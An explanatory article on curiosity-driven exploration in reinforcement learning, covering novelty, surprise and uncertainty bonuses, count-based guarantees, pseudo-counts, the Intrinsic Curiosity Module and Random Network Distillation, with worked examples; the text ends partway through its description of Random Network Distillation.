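# Curiosity-driven exploration: scoring experience by uncertainty and novelty, and the safety risks

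## What a curiosity bonus is, and what novelty and uncertainty measure

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of machine learning methods for programs that learn by trial and error. Besides the reward for its task, the program receives a second reward for encountering things that are new to it or that it cannot yet predict. Researchers call this second reward an intrinsic reward, or a curiosity bonus. It is useful because in many tasks the task reward is so rare that a program acting at random may never find it, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. The bonus also affects what the program seeks, which is why AI safety researchers are interested in it.

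### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed. Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one walk through a maze, after which the environment resets. Reward for the task itself, such as for scoring points in a game or giving a correct answer, is called extrinsic reward.

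An agent that wants a large total has to weigh reward now against reward later. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum, or return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

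Learning then shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. This works well when rewards are frequent. But when every return so far has been zero, no action looks better than any other, so there is no basis for changing the policy.

### Why random behaviour fails when reward is sparse

At each step of a 20-step corridor, an agent can either move forward or end the episode. The only reward, worth 1, is at the far end. An agent that picks at random must choose to move forward 20 times in a row to reach it, which has a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. After a million attempts, there is still a 39 per cent chance that the agent has never seen a reward. Each further step doubles the average number of attempts needed, so a 30-step corridor takes about a billion.

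*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses this chain to illustrate the problem of sparse reward, and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notorious among researchers for the same problem. In a well-known variant, the "deep sea" of *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), a random policy likewise reaches the treasure chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode, where N is the size of the grid. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out that repeating one action does not work in the deep sea, because the action that moves the agent right differs from cell to cell.

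The most common simple form of exploration, "ε-greedy", does not help much here. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Before the first reward, no action looks best, so in the corridor the agent does no better than the random agent. A small reward close to the start can make matters worse. *Space-sampled Value Decay* also describes RiverSwim, a test environment in which a swimmer in a chain of six positions earns 5 for staying at the downstream end and 10,000 for swimming at the upstream end. Strokes with the current always succeed, while most strokes against it advance the swimmer only 35 per cent of the time. A swimmer that has found the 5 and makes only occasional random strokes upstream drifts back and almost never finds the 10,000.

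### The general form of the bonus

The standard remedy adds a term to the reward:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × bonus

The bonus comes from the agent's own experience, and the designer picks the coefficient β, which sets how much task reward a unit of bonus is worth. In *Curiosity-driven exploration* (2023), a review of neuroscience and computational models, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues describe this weighted sum as the traditional approach in machine learning. They think the evidence from brains better fits an alternative in which two policies, one for each kind of reward, run in parallel and compete over the next action.

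In the corridor, the bonus lets the agent learn one step at a time instead of having to guess all 20 actions correctly at once. The agent receives a bonus the first time it reaches step 3, even though it hasn't yet found the reward at the far end. It therefore learns to reach step 3 reliably, and from there it can try step 4. An ideal explorer that remembered every dead end and always chose an untried action would need at most 21 attempts, since each failure rules out one wrong action. Real agents need many more because they adjust their policies gradually, but they now earn reward for progress along the corridor, not only for reaching the end.

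As long as the extrinsic reward is zero everywhere the agent has been, the bonus is its entire objective. Lowering β to a smaller positive value does not make such an agent less curious in practice, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. β can affect that ranking only once there is some task reward to weigh against the bonus.

The bonus also helps determine the agent's training data. An image classifier is usually trained on a fixed set of pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data by acting. If the bonus is high for unfamiliar rooms, the agent visits them and learns mostly about rooms. It learns nothing about what it never had a reason to visit.

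### Novelty, surprise and uncertainty

Designers have rewarded agents for several different things under the name of curiosity, and the terms for them are often confused. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, criticize researchers for using "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably. In their account, an input is novel if the agent has nothing similar enough stored in memory, while surprise measures how far an outcome departs from the agent's prediction. Uncertainty is the spread of outcomes the agent still considers possible, so unlike surprise, it exists before the outcome is known.

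Everyday cases pull the three apart.

- **Novelty alone.** A person watches a first total solar eclipse, at the minute the newspaper gave. Darkness at noon is unlike anything in memory, but it was fully expected and nobody doubted that it would come.
- **Surprise alone.** Barto and colleagues offer the car door that turns out to be locked just after its owner pressed the unlock button. A locked car door is a familiar thing, and the owner was in no doubt. The prediction was simply wrong.
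- **Uncertainty alone.** Two switches by the hall door work the hall light and the porch light, and after years in the house the owner still cannot remember which is which. The switches are thoroughly familiar, and neither result will cause much surprise, but beforehand the owner does not know.

A sequence of letters makes the first distinction exact. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the repeating pattern AAABAAAB… with a random sequence in which A turns up 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. B is equally rare in both. One common formula for novelty, which Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use in their simulations, takes the negative logarithm of how often something has occurred:

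novelty(x) = −log (visits to x ÷ all visits)

In base 2, this gives B a novelty of 2 bits and A a novelty of about 0.4 bits in either sequence. Surprise can be calculated the same way, using the predicted probability instead of the past frequency. In the random sequence, B then also has a surprise of 2 bits. In the repeating sequence, an observer who has learned the pattern predicts every B with certainty, so the surprise is zero. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human exploration, makes the same distinction: surprise depends on the current situation, the chosen action and a learned model of the world, while novelty depends only on how infrequently a state has occurred.

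Barto and colleagues concede that novelty usually, perhaps always, comes with some surprise, because an agent with any expectations would have expected something else. They also object to treating rarity as novelty, since an event that happened only once can still be familiar if it left a vivid memory. Count-based formulas use rarity anyway because it can be computed, which seems reasonable for an agent in a maze but less so as a theory of human memory. The distinction between novelty and surprise is still used in engineering. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) defines novelty by rarely encountered states and surprise by prediction error, and treats them as complementary signals.

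Novelty also depends on how far back the comparison goes. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work Barto and colleagues review, distinguished things a creature has not encountered in the last few minutes from things it has never encountered. Similarly, an episodic curiosity bonus compares an input only with the current episode, while a lifelong bonus compares it with all the agent's experience so far.

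### Uncertainty that learning can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the world, which is called aleatoric, or from lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds on both questions, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no available information would settle the coin toss.

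A curiosity bonus can waste the agent's time if it doesn't distinguish uncertainty that the agent can reduce by learning from randomness that it can't. Mantiuk and colleagues imagine a child with two new toys, one that lights up whenever the child presses a button and one that flickers at random. A bonus for raw prediction error would keep rewarding attention to the second toy indefinitely, even though there is nothing more to learn about it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Designers would rather reward information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

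A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models separately, an ensemble, and see whether they disagree. Suppose ten models forecast a coin toss and all ten say 50 per cent heads. Their average forecast is 50 per cent, which is one bit of uncertainty, and each model on its own is just as uncertain. Now suppose five models are sure of heads and five are sure of tails. The average forecast is again 50 per cent and the total is again one bit, but no single model has any doubt, so all of the uncertainty lies in the disagreement between them. The usual measure is this subtraction:

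epistemic uncertainty = uncertainty of the average forecast − average uncertainty of the separate forecasts

It gives 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

Not everyone accepts that reading. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case much like the second one. Epistemic uncertainty there is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it means the number of explanations still possible, because only two are left. The boundary between epistemic uncertainty and randomness can also change. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss becomes partly predictable to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the same toss can count as aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

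Young (2026), in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young's example has two places and one hidden fact. Every training example comes from the first place, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the fact. At the second place, the label is the fact. The learner's uncertainty about the second place is epistemic on the standard measure, but no number of examples from the first place would reduce it. A single observation at the second place would remove it.

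This should matter more to an exploring agent than to a passive learner, because the agent's policy decides where its data comes from. A good bonus would send the agent to the second place, but only if the estimate of uncertainty is high there. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can fail to provide such an estimate. Under one kind of training, the models converge on the same answer, so their disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty is unchanged. Under another, the disagreement reflects only the models' random initialization. Neither proof covers every ensemble in use, but together they are a good reason not to treat disagreement as a direct measurement of ignorance.

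### Multiplying novelty by uncertainty

Since novelty and uncertainty come apart, a designer may want to reward only inputs that have both. The product score does this:

score(x) = novelty(x) × uncertainty(x)

The score replaces the bonus in the general formula. When neither factor is negative, the score is near zero if either factor is near zero. Adding the factors instead of multiplying them has a different effect, as some made-up values between 0 and 1 show.

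| Input | Novelty | Uncertainty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eclipse, first seen and fully predicted | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| The familiar but unlearned light switches | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Something moderately new and moderately unclear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| An unfamiliar machine with unmarked controls | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The eclipse's bonus is more than half the machine's if novelty and uncertainty are added, but about an eighteenth of it if they are multiplied. Multiplying also keeps the ranking of inputs the same if the designer doubles the novelty scale, because every product doubles. With a sum, that change would tilt the ranking towards novelty.

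The product score has many versions. They differ in how they estimate each factor, and some multiply two kinds of novelty, such as episodic and lifelong novelty. Other pairs of motives can be combined in similar ways. Mantiuk and colleagues combine information gain with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next, and try both adding and multiplying the two.

When novelty and uncertainty are multiplied, a near-zero value for either one brings the score close to zero, whether or not that value is accurate. If an ensemble's disagreement collapses in the way Young describes, the score vanishes in a place the agent has never been and does not understand, however high the novelty. The score can also be too high. Random static never repeats itself, so a crude measure of novelty always rates it as new, and an uncertainty term that fails to separate randomness from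 ignorance always rates it as uncertain. The product is then high, and both factors reward the agent for watching the static.

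## 1990 to 2010: the first curious learners and the theory of visit counts

### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

Researchers found that curious programs were attracted to random static almost as soon as they built them. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed a system with two learning parts, a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts what the controller will observe next. The controller receives a reward whenever the world model predicts wrongly. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) presents this reward as a way to produce both curiosity and boredom. The controller is curious in that it seeks out situations the model predicts badly. Boredom follows as the model learns from those situations, because its errors shrink, the reward shrinks with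 them, and the controller moves on.

If the situation is random, the controller's reward never fades, which is the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the model predicts tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best forecast is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The controller therefore receives a total reward of 250 over the first thousand tosses and another 250 over the next thousand.

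Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, gave this as the reason for changing the reward. The new system has an extra part, a confidence module, which learns how large the world model's error is likely to be in each situation. The controller now earns the change in that estimate:

bonus = expected error before the latest observation − expected error after it

The bonus is negative if the expected error rises. For the coin, it averages zero once the model has settled on 0.5. If a device always behaves the same way and the model's error on it falls from 0.25 to zero, the bonuses add up to 0.25, ignoring the discount factor. In general, the total bonus from any part of the world cannot exceed the error that learning can remove there.

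Schmidhuber's second reason was that he wanted the system to learn easy things before hard ones. A controller rewarded for error would start with the hardest things, because its errors are largest there.

He tested the new reward in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. The test compared the new reward only with random search, so it shows that the reward worked, but not how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error.

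### Sutton's bonus for neglected actions

Richard Sutton's Dyna agents, also from 1990, learn a model of the world too, and use it to rehearse actions in between real steps. During rehearsal Sutton added a bonus that depends only on time:

bonus = κ√τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. The bonus is 10κ after 100 steps and 100κ after 10,000. It keeps growing until the agent tries the action again, however bad the action looks. This helps if the world may have changed, for instance if a blocked passage has opened, but in a world that never changes the agent keeps rechecking old dead ends forever.

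Schmidhuber objected to this kind of rule because it doesn't account for what the agent could learn. An agent that follows it spends time on parts of the world that its model already predicts well, and on parts where the model is unlikely to improve.

### Learning progress in robots

Rewarding improvement is harder in a robot than in a world of 100 separate states. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) went through the ways it can fail before building their own version. They warned that a robot rewarded for prediction error might keep running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. They noted that this behaviour teaches the robot nothing and can be dangerous.

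A robot rewarded for reducing its recent prediction error has a different problem: it can earn the reward just by switching activities. If it stops doing something it predicts badly and starts doing something it predicts well, its average error drops even if it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore designed their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, to compare errors only between similar situations.

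1. The robot stores every experience: what it sensed, what it did, and what it sensed next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many, the program splits it in two, at the point that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The program averages roughly the last 25 errors in a region and compares the result with the same average from about 15 visits earlier. The fall between the two is the region's learning progress.
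5. The robot usually picks the action that leads into the region with the most progress, and sometimes picks at random.

Some invented figures for three regions show the effect.

| Region | Average error 15 visits ago | Average error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Learnable | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

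A robot rewarded for error goes to the random region and stays there, while one rewarded for progress goes to the learnable region until its error there levels off at, say, 0.05 and its progress drops to zero. The table also shows why progress has to be measured within each region. Otherwise, when a robot moved from the random region to the mastered one, its error would fall from 0.90 to 0.02 and it would receive a reward of 0.88, almost six times the reward for real learning.

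The averaging also matters, because individual errors in the random region fluctuate, and any drop looks like progress. Oudeyer and colleagues criticized Schmidhuber's 1991 formula for comparing the error just before and just after a single experience.

They first tried the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds near a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. Sounds in another range made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds, which made it harder to predict but still learnable. Sounds in the remaining range made the toy move at random. The robot had no information about these effects. It tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and then moved on to the sounds that made it stop. It rarely chose the random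 range after the opening phase.

In the harder, learnable range, the curious robot reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, averaged over 100 runs. But the random robot was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions, because a third of its actions fell in the useful range while the curious robot was still concentrating on the easy one. The researchers also simplified the problem by having the robot maximise only its next reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether learning progress can guide an agent through a long period when nothing is learnable yet.

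They then put a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or bash. It too went from easier activities to harder ones and avoided those it could learn nothing from.

Early in learning, the method can't distinguish a region where the predictor hasn't begun to improve from one where it never will. In the simulation, the errors for both the stopping toy and the random toy rose at first, and only the occasional random actions gave the program enough data to tell the two apart.

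### An early score built from novelty and uncertainty

Luís Macedo and Amílcar Cardoso, at the University of Coimbra, started from the psychology of curiosity. By 2005 they had built agents that explored and mapped unknown environments, driven by surprise, curiosity and hunger. They included hunger to limit exploration, in line with Berlyne's view that creatures explore when no other need is pressing. Macedo's doctoral thesis, *The Exploration of Unknown Environments by Affective Agents* (2006), is also about these agents.

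Macedo and Cardoso measured novelty by Hamming distance, which counts the places where two descriptions differ. If an agent describes buildings by shape, colour, height, roof and use, and a new building differs from the most similar one in its memory only in colour and roof, the new building's novelty is 2. They measured uncertainty by entropy. An agent that can see a building's shape from afar and considers four possible uses equally likely has 2 bits of uncertainty about the use, which it can remove by walking up to the building.

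The agents ranked their possible goals by expected utility and pursued the highest-ranked one. Macedo's *Forms of Distributed Curiosity in the Collaborative Exploration of Unknown Environments* describes a later team of explorers whose curiosity is measured by "the decrease in uncertainty and novelty". This could mean either a sum or a product, so it is an early case of scoring by both quantities, but not clear evidence of an early score that multiplies them.

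According to Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, Berlyne tied novelty to how often a creature has met something before, how recently, and how similar it is to other things the creature has met. Hamming distance measures similarity, Sutton's bonus measures recency, and the theory of visit counts uses frequency.

### Why a count bonus shrinks as 1/√n

None of the systems so far came with a proof that it would find good behaviour. Researchers found such proofs for a simpler bonus, which depends on n, the number of times the agent has taken a particular action in a particular state.

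The reasoning starts with a row of slot machines, each of which pays a random amount between 0 and 1. The player knows only the average of what each machine has paid so far. If a machine's payouts have a standard deviation of σ, the sum of n independent payouts has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of that, σ/√n.

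Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a stricter version that holds for any payouts between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n payouts is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean. For 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 1.36/√n.

| Times tried (n) | Typical error, if σ = 0.5 | 95 per cent margin | Bonus β/√n, if β = 1 |
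|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

After one try, the margin is wider than the whole range of payouts, so the player learns almost nothing from the average. The player needs four times as many tries to halve the margin.

The player then picks the machine with the highest average plus margin, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Suppose machine A has averaged 0.60 over 100 tries and machine B 0.40 over 4 tries. With the margins added, the upper limit of the plausible average is 0.74 for A and 1.08 for B, so the player tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.40, its upper limit drops below A's at B's 17th try overall, and the player goes back to A. The extra tries either reveal a better machine or show that the optimism was unjustified.

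In a maze or a game, actions also lead to new states. Strehl and Littman's agent keeps a table of average rewards and of how often each action led to each state, and plans as if the table were correct and every action paid a bonus:

value of an action = average reward + γ × expected value of the next state + β/√n

The value of the next state includes the bonuses available there and in later states. A rarely tried action ten steps away therefore raises the value of every step toward it, so the agent can make a long trip to explore it. An ε-greedy agent makes such a trip only by chance.

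The coefficient β has to be larger here than for slot machines because a wrong estimate of where an action leads can distort the estimate of the whole future return. With rewards of at most 1, that return can reach 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and Littman's β grows in proportion to this bound, by a factor of 100 when γ is 0.99.

### What the guarantees promise

Strehl and Littman prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their agent's policy is within ε of the best possible from its current state, at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

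|S|²|A| ÷ (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Researchers call a guarantee of this kind "probably approximately correct", or PAC. What counts is that the limit grows only as a polynomial, and doesn't double with every extra step as the random agent's attempts did in the corridor.

The limit is still 200 billion steps for 10 states, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best lower bound Strehl and Littman knew of gives about 2,000 steps for the same case, with the same terms left out, so most of the 200 billion may come from the proof technique rather than the agent. In 2012 Rao and Whiteson complained that this kind of interval estimation needs careful tuning.

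The proof assumes a finite list of states that the agent can recognize, rewards between 0 and 1, and an environment whose rules never change. The guarantee doesn't limit when the bad steps happen, so the agent may do well for a long time, then reach an unfamiliar state and do badly again. It also compares the agent's performance only with the best possible from its current state. Strehl and Littman mention an extreme environment in which the first action permanently sends the agent to either a high-reward half or a low-reward half. An agent in the low-reward half satisfies the guarantee as long as it does nearly as well as possible there. The bonus gives the agent no reason to avoid irreversible steps, and the guarantee doesn't include the reward lost by taking them.

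Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed a bonus that fades much faster:

bonus = β ÷ (1 + n)

With β = 1, Kolter and Ng's bonus is 0.5 after one try, 0.2 after 4 and about 0.01 after 100, a tenth of what 1/√n gives. The 1/√n bonus reflects how wrong the average might be, while Kolter and Ng's reflects how much one more observation could change the agent's estimates. If an agent has seen an action lead left 2 times and right 2 times, one more "left" moves its estimate for left from 50 to 60 per cent. After 50 of each, one more "left" moves it to only 50.5 per cent. Kolter and Ng prove that the total shift in the estimated probabilities is never more than 2/(1 + n).

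Kolter and Ng also measure their agent against a different standard, an ideal Bayesian agent that starts with a probability for every possible set of rules, updates those probabilities with each observation, and plans perfectly over a fixed number of steps H, taking into account what it will learn on the way. Computing that ideal agent's policy is infeasible except in very simple cases. Kolter and Ng's agent comes within ε of it at all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows more slowly with the number of states than Strehl and Littman's, but the two guarantees aren't directly comparable, because the ideal Bayesian agent does well given its starting beliefs and may never find the best policy in its actual environment.

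Kolter and Ng prove that any bonus that fades faster than 1/√n has this drawback. Their example has two actions, a gamble that pays 1 three times out of four and a sure payment of slightly less than 0.75, so the gamble is better on average. After 100 tries, the gamble's observed average is typically off by about 0.04, while the bonus with β = 1 is only 0.01. Ordinary bad luck can then make the gamble look worse than the sure payment, even with the bonus included. The agent switches to the sure payment and never switches back, because it already knows what that action pays and learns nothing more about the gamble. For any bonus of this kind, there is an environment in which this happens with a probability of more than 15 per cent. Sutton's bonus would eventually send the agent back to the gamble, because it grows while the agent stays away.

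The loss in such cases is small, because the trap works only when the two actions are nearly equal. On a five-state chain, Kolter and Ng's agent collected more reward over 5,000 steps than Strehl and Littman's, with each agent using its best β. Kolter and Ng warn that such a small test is only an illustration. Their agent did best with a β of 2.5, but their theorem requires 72, which makes the agent far more curious than the task needs. Tuning β for performance therefore means giving up the theorem's guarantee.

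A count-based bonus also differs from learning progress because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. After a hundred visits each, the mastered, learnable and random regions all have the same bonus of β/10. The bonus shrinks with every visit, which protects the agent from static as long as it recognizes the static as one state. But an agent with a camera rarely gets exactly the same image twice. If it treats each image as a new state, n stays close to zero everywhere and the bonus no longer guides exploration. Later researchers therefore had to find substitutes for counts before they could use the idea with images.

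## 2016 to 2019: counts and prediction errors in deep reinforcement learning

### Counting images that never repeat

By 2016, researchers commonly tested reinforcement learning agents on games for the Atari 2600, a video game console from the 1970s. The agent sees only the screen, and a deep neural network chooses its actions from the image. A plain count bonus is useless in these games. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out that an agent in a large environment rarely visits any state more than once, so the count is almost always zero. Even the simplified images in their experiments, 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, can take 8¹⁷⁶⁴ forms, a number with almost 1,600 digits.

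The agent needs a count for each image that also rises when it sees a similar one. Bellemare and colleagues built such a count from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible image based on the images it has trained on so far. Their model, CTS, estimates the probability of each pixel's shade from the neighbouring pixels above and to the left, then multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. An image made of familiar parts therefore gets a fairly high probability even if the exact image is new.

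The same probability can come from very different counts. Something that appeared once in 10 images and something that appeared 100 times in 1,000 both have a frequency of 0.1. But one more sighting raises the first frequency to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the second only to 101/1,001, or about 0.101. From the same starting frequency, a smaller increase means a larger count.

Let p be the probability that the model gives an image before training on it, and p′ the probability after training on it once. Bellemare and colleagues look for a count N, out of a total n, that would make an ordinary frequency move in the same way:

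p = N/n  and  p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Since p = N/n, the total n equals N/p. Substituting this into the formula for p′ gives p′(N/p + 1) = N + 1. Collecting the terms with N leaves N(p′ − p)/p = 1 − p′, and so

N = p(1 − p′) ÷ (p′ − p)

This N is the pseudo-count.

A predictor of just four symbols makes a good check. It starts every symbol's count at one, so a symbol that has appeared c times in n has probability p = (c + 1)/(n + 4), and after one more appearance p′ = (c + 2)/(n + 5). The two pieces of the formula are then

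1 − p′ = (n + 3 − c) ÷ (n + 5)

p′ − p = (n + 3 − c) ÷ ((n + 4)(n + 5))

Dividing 1 − p′ by p′ − p gives n + 4, and multiplying that by p gives c + 1. The pseudo-count is exactly the true count plus one because the predictor starts every symbol with a count of one. For example, if a symbol has appeared 3 times in 6 symbols, p is 4/10, p′ is 5/11 and N is 4.

The pseudo-count differs from the true count when the model generalizes. For example, a crude model might estimate a screen's probability by multiplying how often a key has been in view by how often a skull has. Suppose the agent has seen eight screens, four with only a key and four with only a skull. A screen with both is new, but the model gives it a probability of 4/8 × 4/8 = 0.25, which rises to 5/9 × 5/9, or about 0.31, after training on it. The pseudo-count is then about 2.9, as if the agent had already seen this screen about three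 times. That estimate is sensible unless the combination matters, for instance because the skull is guarding the key.

Bellemare and colleagues tested CTS on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the chicken alternate between waiting and walking, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then rose roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. However, this pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, which reached 1,285, and its ratio to the pseudo-count for the starting position was also wrong. The designer can make up for an error of scale by adjusting β, but a wrong ratio is worse because it changes which places the agent prefers.

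### Pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge

The bonus follows the 1/√n rule of Strehl and Littman, with the pseudo-count in place of n:

bonus = β ÷ √(N + 0.01)

The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N is zero. With a β of 0.05, the bonus is 0.5 for an image with a pseudo-count of zero, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

Bellemare and colleagues also linked counts to information gain by proving that, for a broad class of density models, the information gain from an image is at most 1/N. A bonus of 1/√N therefore makes an agent explore at least as much as an information-gain bonus would. It also avoids the weakness that Kolter and Ng found in bonuses that shrink as fast as 1/n. But the guarantees for count bonuses apply to pseudo-counts only where they equal the true counts, and Bellemare and colleagues had no proof for images.

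Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. They added the bonus to a Double DQN, an agent whose network estimates the return from each action, and trained that network partly on the returns the agent actually received. After 50 million frames (about ten days of play at 60 frames a second), the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. One run reached 6,600.

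This result also depended on training the network on actual returns. When the researchers stopped doing so, the agent still explored more than one without a bonus, but its estimates became unreliable and its performance quickly got worse. With another learning algorithm, A3C, the bonus led to an average score of only 1,127 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or 143 if losing a life counted as the end of an episode.

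Of 60 Atari games, A3C failed to do much better than random play on 15 without the bonus and 10 with it. On Freeway, the bonus raised the score from 0 to 27. But it lowered the score on Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706, and plain A3C had the best average on slightly more games than A3C with the bonus.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Researchers had also returned by then to prediction error, Schmidhuber's original bonus. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) describes agents that played 14 Atari games and received a bonus for their model's prediction errors. They learned faster than ε-greedy agents overall, but the bonus lowered the score on Q\*bert. The predictor could not adapt quickly when that game changed dramatically, so nearly every state received about the same bonus. The agents scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

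Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, argue that predicting pixels is the wrong goal. In their natural example of the noisy TV problem, an agent keeps watching leaves move in a breeze, although the leaves make no difference to it. They wanted the agent to predict only what its actions could change or what could affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes the bonus in four steps.

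1. **Features.** An encoder, which is a neural network, reduces the current observation to a list of 288 numbers. It does the same for the next observation.
2. **Inverse model.** A second network receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took in between. Its mistakes also train the encoder, which therefore learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
3. **Forward model.** A third network receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
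4. **Bonus.** The agent earns a reward in proportion to the forward model's squared error:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The bars mean that the program subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds the squares. With only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and an outcome of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and a bonus of 0.125η, where the coefficient η sets the scale of the bonus.

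The inverse model prevents a degenerate solution in which the encoder gives every image the same features, making the forward model's predictions perfect and the bonus always zero. The inverse model could not predict the agent's action from identical features. It also keeps the leaves out of the features, because their movement carries no information about the agent's action. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. However, an approaching car may reveal no more about the agent's last action than a leaf does, so the inverse model does little to make the encoder represent it.

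They tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When it started 270 steps from the vest, the A3C agent with ICM learned to find it every time, while A3C alone never did. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in two of its three runs, and a version that predicted pixels always failed. They then replaced 40 per cent of the image with static. ICM still solved the 270-step task perfectly, but the pixel version did much worse than before. The agent could not influence this static, so the test matches the case the inverse model can handle.

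Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with the bonus as its only reward. It crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it from seeing anything new. It never got past a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Because it never reached the other side, it earned no bonus from there and had no signal that there was anything to explore.

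### Random Network Distillation

ICM still requires the agent to predict what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* with a prediction problem that doesn't involve the future. Their method, RND, uses two networks.

1. The target network starts with random weights, and training never changes them. It turns any image into a list of numbers that has no meaning but is always the same for the same image.
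2. The predictor network sees the same image and tries to produce the same list. It trains on the images that the agent encounters.
3. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists:

bonus = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

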